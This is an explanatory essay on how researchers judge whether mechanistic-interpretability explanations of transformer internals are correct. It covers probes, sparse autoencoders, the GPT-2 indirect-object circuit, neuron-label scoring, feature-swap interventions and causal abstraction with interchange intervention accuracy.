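# How to judge whether an explanation of a transformer's internals is correct

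## Transformer activations, and what an explanation of them claims

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Most current AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, use this design. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but the behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights that training sets automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They produce explanations such as "this component looks for a name that has already appeared", but have no agreed way to judge whether these are correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this lack of accepted evaluation standards among the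 field's open problems.

### From tokens to activations

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it has only 124 million parameters and twelve layers, and researchers have long studied its internals. Suppose its input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model first splits the text into fourteen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a list of 768 numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The twelve layers then update each position's list in turn. This running list is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, and all the values it could take at that layer make up the layer's latent space.

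Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads go first, twelve per layer, and they move information between positions. From the activation at each position a head computes three shorter lists, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values (after one more matrix multiplication) to the current position. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Then the MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately: it multiplies the activation up into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result back down to 768 numbers. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

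$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

These equations only add to the stream, so the last activation is the sum of the starting list and everything the heads and MLPs added. The model multiplies the last activation at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the last activation is a sum, we can calculate how much a single head raised or lowered the logit of "Mary".

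### Why a single number rarely means anything

There is little reason to expect each of the residual stream's 768 coordinates to stand for one thing. The heads and MLPs read and write the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the latent space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. Information lies along directions that combine many coordinates, which is called distributed representation. The entries inside an MLP, its neurons, are more natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But they often respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

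The leading explanation for why a neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, studied it in small networks trained on artificial data, one of which had to represent five features in two dimensions. The five can be pictured as directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. A reading of one feature then also picks up about 31% of the strength of each neighbour and a negative amount from the two on the far side, which a function that sets negative numbers to zero can remove. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, but a lot if they tend to occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues,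 who found that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Most researchers now look for directions. A *feature* is a pattern in activations, often a direction, that they take to stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues require that the feature predict the concept and that changing the feature also change the related behaviour, so correlation alone is not enough.

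A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property can be recovered from those activations. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the property can't be recovered, since a different probe might have succeeded, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It expands an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$, nearly all zeros, and rebuilds $h$ from it:

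$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training often minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many active entries. Each entry of $f$ is a candidate feature. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a public autoencoder that turns the 768 numbers at layer 8 of GPT-2 small into 24,576 features, each with a short label written by a language model.

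An *intervention* changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some other set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across that set. Patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. Interchange interventions, which test a network against a proposed algorithm, are a form of patching.

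A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components that carries out a particular behaviour. To run a circuit by itself, experimenters ablate everything outside it.

### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), and the circuit they found has become the field's standard example. The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from fifteen templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of cases, and the gap averaged 3.56.

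Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent along one path with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and measured how far the gap fell. Then they looked for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they describe it as carrying out three steps: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

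At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce the same information in another way, using previous-token heads that copy information about each token to the token after it. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information from the second "John" and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the copying matrices of these heads, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

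The circuit also includes negative name-mover heads, which lower the correct name's score, and backup name-mover heads, which normally do something else but take over when the name-movers are knocked out. Knocking out every name-mover therefore shrank the gap between the two names' scores by only 5%. The full circuit, run alone, keeps 87% of the gap.

### Four claims

An explanation of how GPT-2 small handles this sentence could be claiming any of the following, in rising order of ambition.

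1. *Content*: an activation contains some information, for instance that "John" has appeared before.
2. *Use*: the model relies on that information to produce its answer.
3. *Role*: a particular component does a particular job, such as copying a name.
4. *Algorithm*: the whole computation follows a certain procedure, such as the three steps above.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues draw almost the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). They trace them to neuroscience, where researchers had already learned that decoding a signal from a brain area, or silencing the area, does not reveal what it computes. The distinctions matter because people often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

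An explanation can be right about what an activation contains but wrong about how the model uses it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran 300 indirect-object prompts on GPT-2 small, which failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object changing hands was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. (They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so their overall accuracy of 80% is not comparable with the 99.3% above.) One feature, with a label about cryptographic keys, was on average 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Removing it didn't help, as accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The activation does contain the information that keys are involved, but there is no sign that this feature causes the failure by making the model confuse house keys with encryption keys and lose track of the names. The experiment rules out only the simplest version of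 that explanation, and several features together, or something in an earlier layer, might still cause the failure.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case from a different task. On trials where the model had just output a wrong answer, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

The model uses its two induction heads in the Mary sentence, but not in their expected role. Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns: having seen A followed by B, they raise the probability of B after the next A. These two do that on random repeated sequences, but in the Mary sentence the pattern would favour "went", the word after the first "John", which doesn't help. Wang and colleagues patched the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Altering the information about where the first "John"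 stood produced at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when they changed the name but kept the position. The heads therefore act as pointers to a position, and a researcher who relied on the textbook label would get their role wrong. The explanation of the negative name-movers also changed. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) later redescribed them as heads that lower the probability of a word the model is already about to repeat.

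The roles can also be right while the algorithm is wrong. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last clause makes both names occur twice, so the three-step procedure drops both and has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 77% of the time. Its error rate rises from 0.7% to 23.4%, so repetition clearly matters, but it isn't the only thing that does. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the isolated circuit on such variants and found that it did *better* than the full model, with most heads keeping their usual attention patterns. The isolated circuit suppresses the name at the subject's second mention, which is always the wrong answer on these prompts. In the full model, one S-inhibition head splits its attention between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary".

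Wang and colleagues could fairly limit their claim to sentences from their own templates. On those sentences, "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" always give the same answer, so getting the answer right is no evidence for one rule over the other. The circuit also failed their toughest check. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets for which the two differed by 3.09, nearly the whole original gap.

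### What a benchmark would need

A benchmark consists of items to answer, reference answers, and a rule for scoring responses against them. In mathematics, an item can be a statement to prove. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, needs no reference proof because the statement and the rules of logic serve as the reference answer. Two very different proofs can both pass, since either one establishes the statement. In a coding task, the item describes what a program should do, the reference answer is a set of inputs with their expected outputs, and the scoring rule is to run the program and compare. This check is less strict, because a wrong program can pass if the tests cover too few cases. Still, whoever wrote the tests knew what the program was for and could work out each expected output from that.

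The request "say what this activation means" is ambiguous even when the activation is clearly identified, such as the 768 numbers from layer 8 at the final "to". Possible answers include "a name comes next", "John has appeared twice", "the first John was the fourth token" and "the answer is Mary". All four could be true as claims about the activation's content, but the request might instead be about its use. Interventions can score claims about use, but the score depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the original activation and on which sentences are tested. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation too noisy and reasonably switched to averages over sentences with three unrelated names, but nothing in the model required that choice.

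Even for this one behaviour, the published circuit is an imperfect reference answer, because it is itself an explanation, with gaps its discoverers reported and at least one role that later work revised. Scoring against it measures agreement with Wang and colleagues, and an AI explainer may be drawing on their paper. GPT-5's description of the circuit, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces, refers to the published heads. Some researchers avoid the problem by planting the answer in advance, as *Pando* (2026) does with a known decision tree.

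GPT-2 small's weights came entirely from training, which adjusted them wherever that improved next-token prediction and left no record of what any weight or activation was for. The weights themselves describe the computation exactly, but a person could work through all the arithmetic by hand without learning what an activation means. An explanation is supposed to be shorter and to use human concepts, and training did not have to produce a network with only one such explanation. Barez and colleagues note that even a label like "previous-token copier" depends on the level of description a researcher picks. They leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, meaning an answer known independently of the explanation.

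## Plausible, predictive and causal tests of an explanation

Researchers have no agreed reference answer to compare an explanation with, so they test whether a reader finds it convincing, whether it predicts activations on new text, or whether changing an activation has the effect that the explanation implies. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Why a convincing label proves little

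Two terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, have become standard. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Suppose a model marks a film review as negative because the review ends in "2/10". An explanation that points to the word "tedious" is plausible but unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell that it is unfaithful from the explanation alone.

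Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued that researchers should not use human opinions of an explanation to test its faithfulness. If people could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing it with a human-written explanation doesn't test faithfulness either, because a model can reach the right answer for a strange reason, and a faithful account of that reason will look wrong. They also thought it unproductive to call a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since every explanation leaves something out, and preferred to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

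*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, showed how a convincing label for a neuron can be wrong. Researchers usually labeled a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by collecting the sentences that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the same neurons with sentences from several sources, including Wikipedia, books and Quora questions. A neuron's top sentences from one source often shared an obvious theme, while its top sentences from another shared a different one. Someone who looked at only one source would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

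They attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's latent space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. The same illusion appeared with combinations of neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't avoid it.

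A reader can reject a label that doesn't fit the examples shown, but can't know about the examples left out. People are also good at finding themes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that standard methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

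A label is easier to refute if it is used to predict activations on text that its author has not seen. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to score labels automatically. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps.

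1. GPT-4 received a few passages on which the neuron was very active, with the activation written next to each token, and produced a short label.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 received the label and some different passages, without their activations. It had to guess the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculated the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

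If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The table below uses invented numbers to apply it to one sentence and two rival labels for one neuron.

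| | It | may | rain | in | May | and | in | June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Guess from "months of the year" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Guess from "the word *may*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

For "months of the year", the top of the fraction is 100 and the bottom is $\sqrt{72 \times 150} \approx 104$, which gives a score of 0.96. For "the word *may*", the top is only 60 and the bottom is the same, so the score is 0.58. The better label scores higher. But "the start of summer" would lead to guesses of 10 for May and June and 0 for everything else, so it would also score 0.96. Distinguishing this label from "months of the year" would need a passage that mentions some other month, such as December.

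The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of passages. Bills and colleagues mixed passages on which the neuron was most active with passages drawn at random. If a neuron responds to May and June but not to December, its most active passages will hardly ever contain December, and the random ones will rarely mention a month at all. A label that is too broad, such as "months", can then get a high score because few or no passages expose the error. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out a related limit, which Bills and colleagues had acknowledged. The score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something that merely goes along with it, and the second kind of label may fail when the text changes.

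Even on this test, only slightly more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the model, had labels that scored 0.8 or higher.

Huang and colleagues then tested the best of these labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. A label has a false positive when it covers text on which the neuron doesn't fire, and a false negative when the neuron fires on text that the label doesn't cover. They also patched the neuron's activation from one input into another, to see whether the model's output changed as it should if the neuron represented the concept. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

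The best method so far for scoring explanations is probably the one in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability startup Goodfire. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each neuron. Another model, acting as judge, then used each description in several tasks.

In one test, the judge had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it got 95% right when the alternatives were random text. This version of the task is easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's concept, so a description that is much too broad could still do well.

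A more informative task combines prediction with intervention. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in the activations that the judge had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was highly active, the guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage, but they were less precise elsewhere. Bills and colleagues had used an earlier form of this check alongside their correlation. The check weights errors by how much they matter to the model. A correlation penalises a bad guess even at a token where the neuron doesn't affect the output, and it can give too little weight to a bad guess where the neuron decides the next word.

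In a reverse test, a model could use one of the judge's descriptions to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but other things may drive it too. Huang and colleagues' search for false negatives was meant to catch those.

A description can help the judge enough to earn a high score of this kind and still give a reader false information. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to reconstruction, which tests a description by rebuilding the whole activation from it. They argue that the description may contain enough information to identify the activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

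### What interventions add

Probes have a similar problem, because they can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog", for example, always had tag 7, and found that the same kinds of probe could learn to predict the tags. ELMo could not have been using these tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up after it was trained.

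A probe with one hidden layer still got about 93% of the random tags right, because the activation reveals which word is present and the probe can memorise each word's tag. A simpler linear probe got about 71% right. Both scored about 97% on the real task, so accuracy on that task alone did not distinguish them. Hewitt and Liang proposed reporting a probe's *selectivity*, its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. This was about 26 points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

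High selectivity makes it more likely that the information was already there in a convenient form, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses it. To find out whether the model relies on the information, one has to change it and see whether the output changes.

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. They traced which features had contributed to the answer and found a group that they labelled "Texas". At this stage the two-step account was only a hypothesis. They then replaced the Texas features with "California" features, and the model answered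 "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and substituting features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

If the model had kept answering "Austin", that would have been evidence against the two-step account. The result shows that those features carry the identity of the state, or something close to it, and that the answer depends on this information. It doesn't show that the model reasons only in two steps, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

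The swap also doesn't fully settle what the features mean. It could produce the same result if the original features stood for "the answer is Austin" and their replacements for "the answer is Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues found a separate group of features that promotes the word "Austin", which makes the "Texas" label more likely to be right. A direct test would be to make the same swap in a question about something else, such as the state's governor. If the features stand for the state, that answer should change too.

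A more basic difficulty is that the Texas features belong to a *replacement model* rather than to Claude itself. In this model, a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, replaces Claude's MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues trained the transcoder to imitate the MLPs' outputs using sparse features, because these are easier to label than neurons. For each prompt, they also added corrections for the transcoder's errors and copied the attention patterns from Claude. The corrections have no labels, so anything that happens inside them stays unexplained. Because the attention patterns are copied, the replacement model also doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

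An explanation produced by this procedure primarily explains the replacement. Šekrst and Geld argue that the usual evidence for a transcoder's faithfulness is that its outputs match those of the component it replaces, but different mechanisms can produce matching outputs. They also give the main reason not to dismiss the Dallas result, which is that Lindsey and colleagues measured the effect of the swap in the original model, Claude, which answered "Sacramento". A transcoder that badly misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear in the original model. Testing the original model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the experimenters could manipulate only the features that the transcoder provided.

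A failed intervention can also mislead. Because GPT-2 small has backup heads, a researcher who only knocked out the name-movers might have concluded that they don't matter. A positive result can mislead too, since a large enough change may push the model into a state that no real input would produce.

Lindsey and colleagues' method takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, and a few successful swaps can't test a whole algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is meant to test one systematically. It measures the share of many such swaps after which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction.

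### Do most neurons have one job?

All of these distinctions came up in a public argument in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, challenged the view that neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. He had co-written some of the research that helped establish that view and had started the OpenAI project that scored GPT-2 XL's neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

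A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models like Qwen3 can activate strongly in either direction, and the two poles can have different functions. The 90% is a share of poles, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two successes.

Cammarata now thinks that a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, detects V shapes. Researchers had cited the neuron for years as proof that networks pack unrelated things together, because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new label sounds better than "cats and cars", and it also covers cases that the old one leaves out and excludes others. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a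 similar case from a language model, where a neuron for "pr" also fired on apparently meaningless strings of characters. The strings were encoded web addresses, and Cammarata found "pr" words in them when he decoded them.

Examples like these show that some neurons looked confusing because people had labelled them badly. They also show that it is hard to tell when a label has failed, since a clever reader can find a link between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which come from Italy. The link is satisfying once someone points it out, but testing whether the neuron tracks Italian products would mean checking how it responds to olive oil, or to sports cars from Japan.

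Cammarata allows a neuron's job to include related meanings. He describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation, but someone else could reasonably count two or three separate meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but objected that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

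Cammarata concedes much of this. His percentage of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as "one thing", and he included it mainly because early readers wanted a rough number. He doesn't think much depends on where one draws the line. That may be fair for deciding how to study networks, but the percentage can't be more precise than the definition of "one thing".

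The new 90% figure can't be compared directly with the OpenAI project's finding that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. As thezvi notes, the two figures come from different models and use different criteria. The new one counts neurons with one main job, while the older one counts neurons whose labels earn a high simulation score. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the increase from 1.7% is far too large to be due to chance. It is still unclear how much of it comes from better tools and how much from a more generous criterion.

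Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided the predictive evidence in November. They studied a different Qwen model, so their results support the general idea but do not test the 90% figure. They also make a weaker claim, that the majority of neurons have either one group of functions or one that matters far more than the rest, and they accept that some neurons really have several meanings.

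In their ablations, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run from the model's expert layers (blocks of MLP neurons, of which the model uses only some for any token). The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. A label can therefore leave out most weak activations with only a modest drawback. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so the removed activations could still have a large effect on some rare behaviour, which would matter to anyone using the labels to look for one.

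The best causal evidence comes from a separate group. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, carried out as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The output makes the connection between these prompts obvious, whereas a list of the inputs would look like an arbitrary mixture, and the automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

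In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less. This gives some support to Cammarata's view, but a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs. The "John" neuron also shows why we should be careful about calling either kind of label a neuron's meaning, since a label for its inputs and a label for its output can both be accurate and have little in common.

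Cammarata now thinks it is better to ask what a neuron "lets through and what it keeps out" than what it means. In the passage, which Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. Counting the neurons that have one main concept can't establish that a neuron plays such a role. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved are recognisably related to the fact. Nanda's other worry, which Hindustan Times reports, is that a neuron with a harmless label could contribute to something harmful when it fires together with others, and a list of labels for single neurons would not reveal this.

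## Matching a network to an algorithm by causal abstraction

Interchange intervention accuracy comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*, the most developed formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the theory to neural networks, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presented a more general version of it.

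### The matching condition

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its input, activations and output. An algorithm is also a causal model, whose variables are the quantities a person would write down while following it, such as a running total. In either model, one can intervene by setting a variable to a chosen value and recomputing the variables that depend on it.

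An *alignment map* connects the two models. For each variable in the algorithm, it specifies a site, which is the part of the network's activations that should hold the variable, and a way to read the variable's value from that site. Let $N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)$ be the state of the network when it processes the input $x$ with the activations $I$ set to $i$. Let $A$ be the algorithm, and let $\tau$ translate from the network's terms into the algorithm's. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, count the algorithm as an abstraction of the network if

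$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input and every intervention. To get the left side, one intervenes on the network and then translates the result. To get the right side, one translates the input and the intervention first, and then intervenes on the algorithm. Both routes must give the same result.

Without interventions, the condition requires little more than correct answers from the network. Interventions make it harder to meet, because two algorithms that give the same answer on every input can give different answers when an intermediate value changes.

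Nobody can try every intervention, since an activation can take infinitely many values. An *interchange intervention* uses only values that arise on real inputs. The experimenter runs the network on a base input $b$, but replaces the activation at one site with the activation that a source input $s$ produces there. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two answers match:

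$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\tau(N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)) = A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $V$ is a variable of the algorithm, and $L$ is its site in the network. The subscript $L\leftarrow s$ means that $L$ takes the value it has on input $s$, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In principle the average runs over all pairs of inputs, but experimenters usually have to sample them. They treat a score below 100% as a sign of approximate abstraction, though guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no task.

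### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $a+b$ at one site, holds $c$ at another, and then adds the two. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base run's value at the $a+b$ site with the source run's changes the sum there from 3 to 9, so if the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 12.

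The table below shows the test applied to two invented networks. Each has two hidden units and outputs their sum. The "$a+b$ network" stores $a+b$ in the first unit and $c$ in the second. The "$b+c$ network" stores $a$ in the first unit and $b+c$ in the second. Both always output $a+b+c$, so we can't tell from their outputs on ordinary inputs which one adds $a$ and $b$ first. In each row, the experimenter copies the first unit's value from the source run into the base run.

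| Base | Source | Predicted answer | $a+b$ network | $b+c$ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| (2, 7, 1) | (3, 7, 5) | 3 + 7 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| (5, 0, 4) | (1, 8, 2) | 1 + 8 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| (6, 3, 2) | (0, 9, 7) | 0 + 9 + 2 = 11 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| **IIA** | | | **100%** | **25%** |

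The $b+c$ network passes in the second row only because the base and the source have the same $b$. If the inputs are single digits, one pair in ten has the same $b$, so the network's IIA over all pairs is 10%. An experimenter who used only those pairs would measure 100% and accept the wrong algorithm.

A perfect score over all pairs is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it also depends on what the network uses. If the network used information about $c$ from the first site, the swap would bring in the source's $c$ and make the answer wrong. The test therefore checks content, use and role together. If every variable in the algorithm passes, including in combination, the results also support the claim about the whole algorithm, at least on the inputs tested.

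A perfect match doesn't show that the algorithm is detailed enough to be useful. An algorithm that computes $a+b+c$ in a single step has no intermediate variables to swap, so any network that adds correctly matches it perfectly.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to two real networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined negation with words like "every" and "some", and a tree-structured logic program supplied the correct labels. A classifier based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test right, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%. Using swaps, the researchers found that the BERT classifier partly followed the tree-structured procedure, but they found no such structure in the LSTM.

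### Learning where a variable is stored

The 2021 method looked for each variable in a particular group of neurons. The method can miss an algorithm that the network carries out, because information often lies along directions that combine many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

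For the input (0, 1), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, which gives −1.20 and the answer "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which gives 0.08 and the answer "true". One hypothesis is that the first hidden number holds the first input. If so, copying 0.60 from the second run into the first should produce "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer remains "false" and the hypothesis fails.

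Swapping works in different coordinates. Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees gives the two inputs as the new coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating forward gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". All the other swaps work too, so the earlier failure came from looking at single neurons.

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds a suitable rotation automatically. The experimenter writes down an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions to give each variable. A program then repeats these steps for many base and source inputs:

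1. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both activations, $h_b$ and $h_s$, by the same rotation matrix $R$.
2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
3. Let the network continue from the altered activation, and compare its answer with the algorithm's prediction.
4. Adjust $R$ slightly so that the predicted answer becomes more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone.

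The altered activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_{\text{rest}}\,R\,h_b + P_V\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $P_V$ keeps the coordinates that belong to the variable and $P_{\text{rest}}$ keeps all the others. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had used the same kind of swap to train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. In DAS the network stays fixed and the map changes. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which its developers applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

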